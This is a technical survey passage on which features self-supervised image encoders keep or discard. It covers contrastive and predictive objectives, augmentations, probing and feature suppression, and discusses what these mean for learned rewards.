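# Which features self-supervised objectives preserve, which human-relevant distinctions they erase, and what this means for learned rewards

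## Pretext objectives and three ways to lose a feature

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. The network is usually an encoder, which turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers called the input's embedding or representation. In place of labels, researchers give the network a task, called a pretext objective, whose answers are in the data itself. Early pretext objectives for images included working out where one patch of a picture sits relative to another, filling in a missing region, and colouring a greyscale photo. Researchers use these tasks to train the encoder, since the answers themselves have little use.

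An engineer who wants to sort photographs, estimate depth or score a robot's behaviour can then pass each image through the encoder and train a small model on the embeddings. An encoder whose weights stay fixed during this second stage is called frozen. One expensive training run can then serve many uses. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) trained an image encoder with 7 billion parameters and reached state-of-the-art object detection with its weights frozen. But the small model receives only the embedding, so it cannot use any feature of the photograph, such as a cup's colour or position, that the encoder did not preserve.

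### Contrastive, predictive and cycle-consistency objectives

Contrastive objectives train on pairs of views that count as the same thing, called positive pairs. For example, a pair might be two different crops of one photograph of a dog, with one crop tinted. Training pulls the embeddings of the two crops together and pushes them away from the embeddings of other photographs, usually with a loss called InfoNCE. The second view can also be a caption or a neighbouring video frame. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) describes a related non-contrastive family, which also pulls positive pairs together but keeps embeddings distinct by means other than pushing.

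Predictive objectives train a network to predict a hidden part of the data. For example, a rectangle of the frame might be covered in a video of someone pouring tea. A reconstruction objective trains the network to predict the missing pixels, while a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only the embedding of the missing part.

Cycle-consistency objectives require a round trip to end where it began. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sentence translated from English into French and back, which should come out as the original sentence. The paper applies the idea to collections of images with no matched pairs, such as horses and zebras. The translated image acts as the embedding, since the return translator receives no other input. Other researchers use the same requirement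 to match moments across two videos of the same task.

Objectives that compare or predict embeddings can lead to collapse, where the encoder outputs the same vector for every input. Its predictions are then perfect, but the encoder is useless. Contrastive training counters this by pushing the embeddings of unrelated inputs apart. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), a video encoder from Meta, instead takes its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, through which no training signal flows.

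### Why an encoder has to discard something

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds almost 200,000 numbers, while an embedding typically holds hundreds or a few thousand. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) worked out what an embedding keeps under an idealised two-view objective, where its r coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They ranked the properties that can be computed from a single view by stability, meaning how well the other view of the same image predicts them. The best possible encoder under this objective keeps only the r most stable properties, regardless of what people might later want to know.

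A task can therefore still be solved to the extent that its answer depends on the retained properties. Luthra and colleagues measured this on photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. At moderate values of r, the best-preserved attributes were retained almost completely, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. They give the example of an encoder trained on recoloured faces, which might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour.

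Hair colour is also an example of a loss by design. A developer who recolours the training images and treats the copies as equivalent is training for invariance to colour, meaning that the embedding stays the same when colour changes. Developers often want this kind of loss. For example, cardiologists don't need speckle, the random grain of ultrasound images. *EchoJEPA* (2026) describes a predictive encoder trained on 18 million heart-ultrasound videos, and argues that the objective suits them because it suppresses speckle and reinforces the shape of the heart's chambers and the motion of its walls.

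Sometimes, though, one wanted feature displaces another. The predecessor of V-JEPA 2.1 computed its loss only on the hidden patches of a video. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspected that this let the visible patches carry information about the whole scene at the expense of their own location, so they added a loss on the visible patches too. The score for segmentation, the task of labelling every region of an image, rose from 22.2 to 33.8, where 100 is a perfect overlap with the true regions. But accuracy at recognising actions fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Supervising the intermediate layers as well brought action recognition back to 72.1% and raised the segmentation score to 38.6. So the conflict came mostly from the training recipe, and not every such trade-off reflects a hard limit on what fits into an embedding.

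### Absent, hard to read, or small

"The encoder lost the feature" can mean different things, and the remedy depends on which is meant. Suppose an encoder turns photographs of a cup on a kitchen counter into two numbers. The first gives the cup's position: −10 at the left end of the counter, 0 in the middle and 10 at the right end. The second is 0.1 if the cup is full and −0.1 if it is empty. Half the photographs show the cup in the middle and a quarter show it at each end. Half the cups are full, and half are red and the rest blue. Position, fullness and color are independent.

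The embedding doesn't include colour, so a full red cup and a full blue cup at the right end both get (10, 0.1). No model trained on this embedding can tell them apart, however large it is and however many examples it gets. A reward computed from the embedding has to give both cups the same score, so if someone cares about the colour, its error can't be reduced to zero.

Now suppose we care whether the cup is at an end of the counter, where it might fall. The embedding fully preserves this information, because the cup is at an end when the first number is far from zero. But it is not linearly readable. A linear function of the embedding changes at a constant rate from left to right, so its values at the two ends average to its value in the middle, and a linear reward can't score both ends lower than the middle.

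Whether the cup is full is linearly readable from the sign of the embedding's second number. But filling the cup moves the embedding by only 0.2, while sliding the cup from the middle to an end moves it by 10, fifty times as far. A score based on distance to a goal image would therefore barely penalize an empty cup when the goal shows a full one.

| Distinction | Accuracy of a fitted linear classifier | Mutual information (nats) | Distance between embeddings |
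|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| End or middle | 0.50 | 0.693 | 10 |
| Full or empty | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.2 |

The distances compare two cups that differ only in that respect. The score for "end or middle" is 0.50 because the left and right ends cancel, so fitting a classifier in the usual way yields no slope. Even the best single cut, one that isolates the right end, would reach only 0.75.

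Trained networks show disparities of scale like the one in the toy example. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others is odd, which is hard. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both tasks with new data. In a setting of this kind, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, although the final step for both was the same sort of linear classification. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clean clusters sorted by the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. A feature's share of the variance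 is therefore a poor guide to whether the network has it. These networks learned from labels, so the figures do not carry over directly to self-supervised encoders.

Of the three ways to lose a feature, making it too small is the easiest to repair. In the toy embedding, dividing each number by its own spread makes a full cup and an empty one differ by 2, while the middle and an end differ by only 1.4. But rescaling magnifies noise as readily as a neglected feature, so someone has to be able to tell the two apart.

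### Probes, mutual information and effective rank

The standard test for a feature is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained on frozen embeddings and scored on fresh examples. The score means little unless it is compared with chance, which is 0.50 for a feature that is present half the time. As the table shows, a chance-level score cannot distinguish an absent feature from one that is hard to read. A high score doesn't prove that the pretext objective kept the feature, since Lampinen and colleagues could decode their easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network. An untrained encoder is therefore a useful second baseline.

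Mutual information measures how much knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the feature, whatever format the feature is encoded in. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for a feature with two equally likely values is log 2, or about 0.693 nats. A value of zero means the feature is absent from the embedding. If the value is high but a probe performs at chance, the feature is present but hard to read. Researchers usually estimate mutual information by training another network to get a lower bound, so a low result may reflect a poor estimator.

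Neither measure shows whether the encoder dropped one feature or collapsed altogether. To distinguish these cases, researchers use effective rank, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) adopted in *RankMe* to check encoders without labels. They stack the embeddings of many inputs into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure the extent of the data along each of its main directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), the exponential of the entropy of those shares. It is 1 if all the spread lies along one direction and 128 if the spread is divided equally among 128 directions.

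Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, combined the three measures. The images were 12 by 12 pixels with a patterned background that changed predictably. A patch in one corner encoded a bit that flipped at random and determined which action would earn a reward. After JEPA training, a probe for the bit scored 0.51 and the estimated mutual information was 0.00 nats. When the same encoder was trained to reconstruct pixels, the probe scored 1.00 and the mutual information was 0.69 nats. The encoders that lost the bit had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so they had not collapsed and still encoded other information about the images. A lack of space in the embedding did not explain the loss either, since widening the JEPA embedding from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe score only to 0.56.

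The results were less clear in a second, simpler environment. Effective ranks there were near 3 because the images contained little to encode. A rank that low doesn't by itself indicate collapse, since the reconstruction encoder kept the bit perfectly at a rank of 3.30. One JEPA variant scored 0.52 on the probe but had 0.11 nats of mutual information, as would be expected if the feature were present but hard to read. This is only a hint, because the standard deviation was 0.09 across three runs.

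Effective rank is a useful test for collapse but a poor one for anything finer. The toy embedding has an effective rank of only about 1.08, because position varies far more than anything else, yet it contains the fullness of the cup exactly. Replacing the second number with random noise as widely spread as the first raises the effective rank to about 2 but erases the fullness. Real encoders can behave similarly. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) documents training runs in which effective rank rose as a feature became less readable. Garrido and colleagues themselves found that high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

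### What makes a distinction human-relevant

None of these measures shows whether a loss matters. A distinction is human-relevant if it changes someone's judgement or preference about an outcome, so its relevance always depends on the person and the task. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that tidies a kitchen. The owner may want plates stacked by colour, cups moved one at a time, and the robot kept well away from an expensive espresso machine. That owner needs an encoder that preserves colour, but a neighbour who only wants the counter clear may well be better served by one that ignores it.

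So we can fault a pretext objective only with respect to a particular use. In the experiments in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021), different downstream tasks benefited from opposite invariances. An encoder that kept everything would leave the choice of features for later, but the irrelevant detail can make a reward harder to learn. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) consider the extreme case of a robot that works from its raw observations. Nothing is missing from those observations, but the robot would need a massive and varied set of human examples to learn a person's reward from them. With fewer examples, it is liable to rely on details that merely happened to accompany good outcomes.

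Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot's representation matches a person's if a linear map can recover from it the features that the person uses to judge the task, with a penalty for every extra dimension. A representation fails this test if a feature is absent or hard to read, but passes if the feature is merely small, since a linear map can multiply it by any amount. The test is sensible for an embedding that will be used to train a linear reward. It is too lenient if the reward is plain distance to a goal image, because nothing rescales the second number and a full cup and an empty one remain 0.2 apart.

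## How augmented views teach an encoder what to ignore

Most contrastive training on images makes each positive pair from a single photograph. Software makes two copies of the photograph and applies random alterations, called augmentations, to each one, such as cropping, mirroring, blurring, shifting the colours or turning it grey. Training pushes the encoder to give both copies nearly the same embedding, so whoever chooses the augmentations also decides, often without meaning to, much of what the encoder will ignore.

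### One training step

A step starts with a batch of K photographs. The program makes two copies of each, with fresh random settings for every copy. The encoder turns every copy into an embedding, and a small extra network called a projection head maps each embedding to the vector that enters the loss. Write zᵢ and zᵢ′ for the vectors of the two copies of photograph i. The InfoNCE loss for this photograph is

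Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ].

Here sim measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ is positive, and a smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. The sum runs over the second copies of all K photographs, which are the true partner and K − 1 others, called negatives. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the true partner from the K candidates.

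Suppose K is 3, τ is 0.5, and the first copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.1 and 0 to the two negatives. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the encoder had collapsed, all three candidates would have the same similarity to the first copy, so the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss would be 1.10. Now suppose every copy has a random tint and the encoder records it, which lowers the similarity between the partners from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss rises to 0.60. A random tint doesn't help identify which photograph a copy came from, so recording it only raises the loss, and training adjusts the weights to stop the encoder from recording it.

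Non-contrastive methods drop the negatives, so they need another way to prevent collapse. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) reviews several. BYOL, like V-JEPA 2.1, takes its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. SimSiam uses the same weights for both branches and blocks the training signal through one of them. Barlow Twins correlates every coordinate of the first augmented copy's vector with every coordinate of the second's, then pushes matching coordinates towards a correlation of 1 and all other pairs towards 0, which rules out a constant output. All three methods still pull the vectors of the two augmented copies together, and this part of the objective removes the tint.

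### The content–style theorem

The same paper gives conditions under which this removal is exact. It assumes that a fixed process f produces every image x from a list of continuous variables z, such as an object's shape and position and the colour of the light. The variables fall into two blocks. The content c is identical in both views, while the style s may change, because the augmentation picks a random subset of the style variables and draws new values for them. Style may depend on content in any way. The theorem also needs four conditions:

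- The process f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each image corresponds to exactly one setting of the variables.
- Almost every combination of the variables has positive probability density.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can reach any value in some neighbourhood of its current one.
- The encoder g is smooth and outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1.

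Training minimises E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)), where x̃ is the altered view, E is the average over pairs, and H is the entropy of the outputs, which is largest when they are spread evenly over their range. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this form as the number of negatives grows. The theorem is that any encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The embedding then determines the content and has no information about the style beyond what the content gives.

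The proof first finds the lowest possible value of the loss. An encoder that uses only content gives both views the same output, so the first term is zero. At least one such encoder also spreads its outputs evenly, which maximises the entropy. Every other minimiser must therefore also have a first term of zero and maximum entropy. If an encoder's output depended on style, the two views of some images would get different outputs with positive probability, and the first term would be above zero. If it merged different contents, it could not spread its outputs evenly.

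The theorem shows that contrastive learning finds what the developer held fixed, whether or not it matters in the picture. A car's colour, for example, counts as content unless the developer shifts colours during training, which makes it style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point this out and urge particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

The theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to, because h can be nonlinear and a linear probe may therefore fail to read content that is fully present. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) shows that if encoders need not be smooth and no two photographs can produce the same augmented copy, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still be useless for later tasks. For example, an encoder could map each photograph and all its copies to a single point. Shuffling these points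 among the photographs would not change the loss, but pictures of cats would no longer lie near each other. Real encoders do much better than this, and the loss alone cannot explain why.

Style can remain predictable from an embedding even when the encoder discards it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained an encoder on synthetic data with five content and five style variables, then tried to predict both from the embedding. R², the share of the variation explained, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for content throughout. For style, it was about 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when the style variables were correlated with each other and partly caused by content. In the second case, a probe can predict much of the style from the content that the embedding retains.

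The size of the embedding also matters. An encoder with fewer outputs than content variables kept only a mixture of the content, while one with more used the spare outputs for style because that raises the entropy. This fits Luthra and colleagues' ranking of features by stability, where an augmentation moves a feature to the bottom of the ranking and the feature is lost if the embedding is too small to hold it.

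### Which augmentations isolate which factors

To test augmentations used in practice, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. They know each object's position, rotation and hue, as well as the lighting and background. They used InfoNCE to train encoders that output eight numbers, then predicted each factor from the embedding. The table gives accuracy for the object's class and R² for everything else.

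| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
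| Hues changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The theorem predicts much of this. Training with colour distortion removes hue from the encoder's features but leaves much of the information about position, while training with crops removes position but leaves the background's hue. Rotating the picture moves the object as well as turning it, so the encoder retains less about both its position and its orientation.

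Recolouring or cropping an image of a teapot does not change its class, so class should count as content in every row of the table. Surprisingly, small crops alone reduce class accuracy to 0.14, which is chance level for seven classes, and the encoder keeps only the background hue among the features in the table. The encoder identifies class reliably only if training combines crops with colour distortion. When the researchers changed the hues in the renderer instead of editing the finished picture, class accuracy stayed at 1.00.

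Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that editing the picture breaks the theorem's assumptions. Colour distortion creates images that the renderer could not produce, with a richer mix of colours than its single hue setting allows, and the encoder may keep some by-product of this instead of class. Image edits also tend to change several factors together, which may violate the third condition. Whatever the cause, the encoder can lose a feature that the augmentation leaves intact (see the next section), so the theorem is a better guide to what an augmentation will remove than to what will remain.

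### Colour jitter and ripe tomatoes

Suppose a packing plant wants to sort tomatoes by ripeness and pretrains an encoder on photographs of single tomatoes. On the colour wheel, red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120. A third of the tomatoes are ripe, with a hue of 10 degrees, a third are turning, at 40, and a third are unripe, at 100. The plant copies its augmentations from *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which followed common practice. The colour jitter has a hue setting of 0.1, which in standard software shifts all the colours in a picture by up to a tenth of the wheel, or 36 degrees, in either direction.

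Copies of a ripe tomato now range from −26 to 46 degrees, and copies of a turning one from 4 to 76. If the tomatoes are otherwise alike, a copy at 30 degrees could have come from either. An encoder that gives all copies of a photograph the same embedding must therefore give ripe and turning tomatoes the same embedding. Copies of an unripe tomato range from 64 to 136 degrees and overlap with copies of the turning one, so all three tomatoes get the same embedding, even though no copy of the ripe tomato has the same hue as a copy of the unripe one. Weaker jitter would not prevent this in a real crop, because the crop has tomatoes of every hue in between, and copies of tomatoes with similar hues would still overlap.

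That is the ideal case, in which the copies agree perfectly. With jitter on every copy, the hues of the two copies still correlate at about 0.76, so a real encoder with spare capacity could benefit from keeping hue. But it would favor the tomato's shape, size relative to the frame and blemishes, which are steadier under jitter. Xiao and colleagues also turned copies grey with a probability of 0.2, which removes hue from those copies.

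Ripeness can also survive as a contrast between the fruit and its stalk. A hue shift rotates every colour in the picture by the same angle, so a red tomato still contrasts with its green stalk and an unripe one still roughly matches it. If the stalk is in view, this contrast is content. For the same reason, a hue shift can hide some signs of plant disease but not others. Brown spots on a green leaf stay visible, but a leaf that has yellowed evenly can look just like a recoloured healthy one.

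### The trade-off between spatial and appearance invariance

Real encoders show the same pattern. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* compares three encoders with the same architecture, trained with the same contrastive method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. Training used only crops and mirror flips for the "Spatial" encoder, only colour jitter, greyscale and blur for the "Appearance" encoder, and all five for the "Default" encoder. The researchers then altered 1,000 photographs and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after, where 1 means the alteration made no difference. They also froze the encoders and fitted linear models on top for several tasks.

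| Encoder | Similarity after hue change | Similarity after rotation | Everyday objects (accuracy) | Flower species (accuracy) | Facial landmarks (R²) | Body pose (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Spatial | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

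Encoders that were more invariant to spatial changes were less invariant to appearance changes, and the Default encoder was in between on both. The invariances also extended to changes that were not among the training augmentations. None of the encoders was trained on rotated images, but the Spatial encoder became far less sensitive to rotation than the others. The same pattern appeared with real changes in the scene. For photographs of the same object from different angles, similarity was 0.88 under the Spatial encoder and 0.64 under the Appearance encoder. For photographs with different exposures, the figures were 0.69 and 0.96.

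The flower result is the closest to the tomato example. The Appearance encoder did no better at naming flowers than a network with random weights, although it reached 0.84 on everyday objects, where the untrained network managed 0.55. Training without crops probably explains some of its weakness, because it trailed the Spatial encoder on every recognition task, but the gap was by far the widest for flowers. The pattern reversed for facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes. The Appearance encoder located them best, and the Default encoder, trained with the recipe most developers use, was considerably less accurate. The evidence from body pose is weaker, because the Default encoder did best there and the Appearance and Spatial encoders were about equal.

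Colour training did not erase colour entirely. On Causal3DIdent images, a nonlinear model could still predict the object's hue from the Appearance encoder with an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the Spatial encoder. For the spotlight's colour, the values were 0.22 and 0.91. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment, colour distortion left an R² of only 0.10 for the object's hue, but their embedding had eight dimensions, while these encoders output about two thousand. This difference in R² is what one would expect if extra dimensions let an encoder retain style information, though the training images also differed, so size may not be the whole explanation.

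The simplest remedy is to keep several encoders and concatenate their embeddings. Concatenating all three raised the average score over six tasks from 0.67 to 0.71. Three separately trained Default encoders combined the same way scored 0.69, and a Default network three times as wide scored 0.67, so the extra size explains only part of the gain. On facial landmarks the combined embedding scored 0.65, close to the specialist's score. However, every image has to go through three networks.

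### A separate subspace for each augmentation

Xiao and colleagues get a similar effect from a single encoder with leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC). If the augmentations are rotation and colour jitter, for example, LooC makes a first view of a photograph with random settings for both, then three more views: one with the same rotation and new jitter, one with the same jitter and a new rotation, and one with new settings for both. The encoder feeds three projection heads, each with its own contrastive loss. For the first head, all views of the photograph count as matches. For the rotation head, only the view with the same rotation counts as a match and the photograph's other views are negatives, so this head can succeed only if the encoder has recorded the rotation. The colour head does the same for jitter.

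The researchers tested this on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with MoCo, a standard contrastive method, as the baseline. A linear probe on MoCo's embedding identified which of four orientations an image was in 61.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Adding rotation to MoCo's augmentations cut this to 43.3% and lowered object recognition from 81.0% to 79.4%. LooC with the same augmentations reached 65.2% for rotation and 80.2% for objects.

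Separating the subspaces improved fine distinctions, adding about 2.5 points of accuracy on a set of 1,010 plant and animal species. Accuracy rose from 36.2% for MoCo to 44.0% for LooC with colour and rotation, and to 46.1% for a version that passes on the outputs of all the heads, but some of this gain came from the extra augmentations and heads. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo the same augmentations and several heads, it reached 43.4%, against 45.9% for the matching version of LooC.

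Recovering a feature can also remove the benefit of ignoring it. Adding the colour head's output to the fully invariant head's output raised species accuracy from 38.5% to 42.9%. Adding the texture head gave a similar gain but lowered accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images from 48.0% to 44.1%, because the classifier relied on texture, which such damage changes.

LooC can be trained without knowledge of the later task, but it requires a list of the transformations that might matter and control over their settings during training. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies the same design to music, and *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) adapts it to satellite images, where one difference between views is when the images were taken. A feature that no listed transformation affects gets no head of its own. The colour head learns to detect artificial jitter, which is only a proxy for the change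 from an unripe tomato to a ripe one.

### Encoding the difference between views

*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list with AdaSSL, a method that uses pairs that differ naturally, such as two photographs of one person or two segments of a video. Ordinary contrastive training would discourage the encoder from keeping whatever differs within such a pair. In AdaSSL, a small network takes both embeddings and outputs a short code r that describes the difference. A second function uses r to edit the first embedding, and the loss compares the edited version with the second embedding. If a person smiles in one photograph and not in the other, r can account for the smile, so the encoder can keep it without increasing the loss.

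An obvious shortcut is to put the whole second embedding into r, so the objective penalizes the amount of information in r or, in another version, the number of nonzero entries in r. The weight of this penalty sets how much of the difference r can describe.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on rendered images of a teapot with ten known factors. InfoNCE with the usual augmentations recovered the factors with an average R² of 0.34. With natural pairs, which shared some factors and differed in others, plain InfoNCE reached 0.82 and the best version of AdaSSL reached 0.93. Most of the improvement came from the better pairs, and a smaller part came from the code r.

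The results on photographs of celebrities were more modest. The researchers formed natural pairs from different pictures of the same person and tested linear probes for 40 facial attributes by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. With weak augmentation, InfoNCE scored 0.27 on ordinary pairs and 0.55 on natural pairs, while AdaSSL scored 0.58. With strong augmentation, ordinary InfoNCE scored 0.597 and AdaSSL 0.601. A version given the true differences in attributes reached 0.68, so r was missing a good deal of that information. One variant of AdaSSL did worse than the plain method when combined with BYOL.

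AdaSSL needs no labels for the transformations, but somebody has to supply pairs that are related in the right way. For the celebrity pictures, this meant knowing who was in each one. The packing plant could photograph each tomato on several days, so that ripeness changes within the pair and the objective favors encoding that change in r. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the method recovers the underlying factors, and they have not yet tried it on uncurated web data.

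### A separate branch for appearance

*Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that depend on appearance, such as judging the weather from a road camera. It trains two encoders side by side. The content branch learns contrastively, and its positive pairs include copies that a generator has repainted in the style of another picture, so it learns to ignore appearance. The style branch must supply the generator with the appearance information for this repainting, which it summarises as texture, contrast and colour at five scales. The layout of the scene reaches the generator by a separate route. A further loss trains a predictor to fill in hidden style summaries from the rest, with the aim of favouring regular features of rain or fog over the position of each drop.

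Without this last loss, the average F1 over 12 weather attributes fell from 0.934 to 0.879 in a smaller training run. In the main comparison, the researchers pretrained the encoders on about 250,000 road images, froze them, and trained a classifier on 25,000 labelled images. The style branch scored 0.971, MoCo-v3 (a later version of MoCo) 0.915, and ST-STORM's own content branch 0.885. I-JEPA, a JEPA for still images, scored 0.873 even though it uses no colour augmentation, so leaving out the jitter is evidently not enough to preserve fine appearance.

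The style branch's advantage was much smaller for melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors recognise partly by colour and texture. It scored 0.943 and MoCo-v3 scored 0.926, on only 1,000 test images. Object recognition did not suffer, since with a classifier trained on all the ImageNet labels, the content branch was 75.4% accurate, compared with 73.8% for MoCo-v3 and 78.4% for the two branches combined.

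The developer has to know in advance that the wanted feature is part of appearance, and the repainting has to vary it. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge that the style branch may be incomplete if the training images or the alterations omit some conditions. The generator also adds computation to training, although the finished encoders do not need it. The packing plant might recover ripeness from the style branch, but lamp colour is also part of appearance, and nothing in the training separates it from ripeness.

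## Why contrastive training can drop features that both views share

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment, an encoder trained with small crops lost the object's class unless training also distorted the colours. This is probably because all crops of a picture share its background hue, which was enough to tell the pictures apart until colour distortion made it unreliable. Researchers call this feature suppression. The class survives the augmentations, so the encoder could keep it and still meet the objective, but it fails to learn the class because an easier feature is enough.

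### Different encoders with the same loss

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) showed that the InfoNCE loss itself allows an encoder to drop features that both views share. They say an encoder suppresses a feature if the embeddings have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, and distinguishes it if different values lead to embeddings in separate regions. With many negatives, InfoNCE approaches an objective like the one in the content–style theorem. Its first term is lowest when the two views of an image have the same embedding, and its second when the embeddings spread evenly, here over the surface of a sphere.

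Suppose every picture shows one arrow. Its colour is an angle on the colour wheel, and its direction is an angle on the compass. The two angles are independent, all values are equally likely, and the augmentations change neither. The encoder maps each picture to a point on a circle. One encoder uses only the colour angle, and another uses only the direction. Both map the two views of a picture to the same point, so the loss term that pulls views together is zero. Both also spread the pictures evenly around the circle, so the term that pushes pictures apart is as low as it can be. Both encoders therefore reach the minimum loss, yet each loses one feature completely. An encoder that adds the two angles also reaches the minimum, and its embedding reveals neither feature on its own, because every total is equally likely for any given colour and for any given direction.

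Robinson and colleagues prove the general result for any number of features, provided that each is uniform on a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. This is compatible with the content–style theorem, which guarantees that the best encoder keeps all the content, because that theorem assumes one output for every content variable. Under that assumption, a smooth encoder that ignored a content variable could not fill the output space evenly. In the arrow example, however, a single feature fills the space by itself.

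Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which a single simple feature is unlikely to fill. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, give a reason why the spare dimensions may not help. Appending zeros to the output of the best possible encoder with a short embedding changes neither the similarities nor the loss, and under a mild condition the longer embedding sits at a saddle point or local minimum. They also calculate that the best achievable loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so moving away from that point would reduce the loss very little. These results show that training can get stuck this way, but not how often it does.

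An encoder can reach a lower loss and still represent some features worse. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of synthetic images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better and shape and texture worse. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss tended to be better for recognising the digits and worse for recognising the objects in the photographs.

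### Adding random bits to digits

*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) reported the first systematic experiments. Their RandBit design adds n channels to an ordinary image, such as an MNIST handwritten digit, much as a colour image has red, green and blue channels. Every pixel in an added channel has the same value, 0 or 1, so together the added channels encode a random n-bit number. The augmentations alter only the original image, so both views carry the same number. Chen, Luo and Li trained encoders with SimCLR, a standard method that applies InfoNCE to each batch, and then fitted a linear classifier to recognise the digits.

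Digit accuracy fell quickly as bits were added, and a few bits stopped the encoder from learning digits at all. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the photograph completely. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and a memory of past negatives did not prevent this. BYOL, which has no negatives, was also affected in a preliminary test. A variational autoencoder, which learns by rebuilding its input, was affected far less.

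A small number of random bits shared by both views can make the digit almost useless for reducing the loss. With 128 candidates, guessing the true partner at random gives a loss of log 128, or 4.85 nats. Two random bits give only four codes, so about 32 of the other images share any given code. An encoder that reads only those bits cannot get the loss below about 3.5, so learning the digits would still help. Ten bits give 1,024 codes, and usually no other image in the batch shares the right one. Reading the bits alone can then cut the loss to about 0.08, so learning the digit as well can lower it only by that amount. Every extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the digit equally useful. Chen and colleagues note that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

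Natural images don't have random numbers attached to them, so they also tried a less artificial competing feature. They placed two digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the second. The table gives a linear classifier's percentage accuracy on the first digit.

| Training | Other digit 20 pixels wide | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
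| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| With labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

The small digit and the augmentations were the same throughout, so the larger digit must have caused the fall. The network trained with labels kept both digits, which rules out a lack of capacity.

### Which feature displaces which

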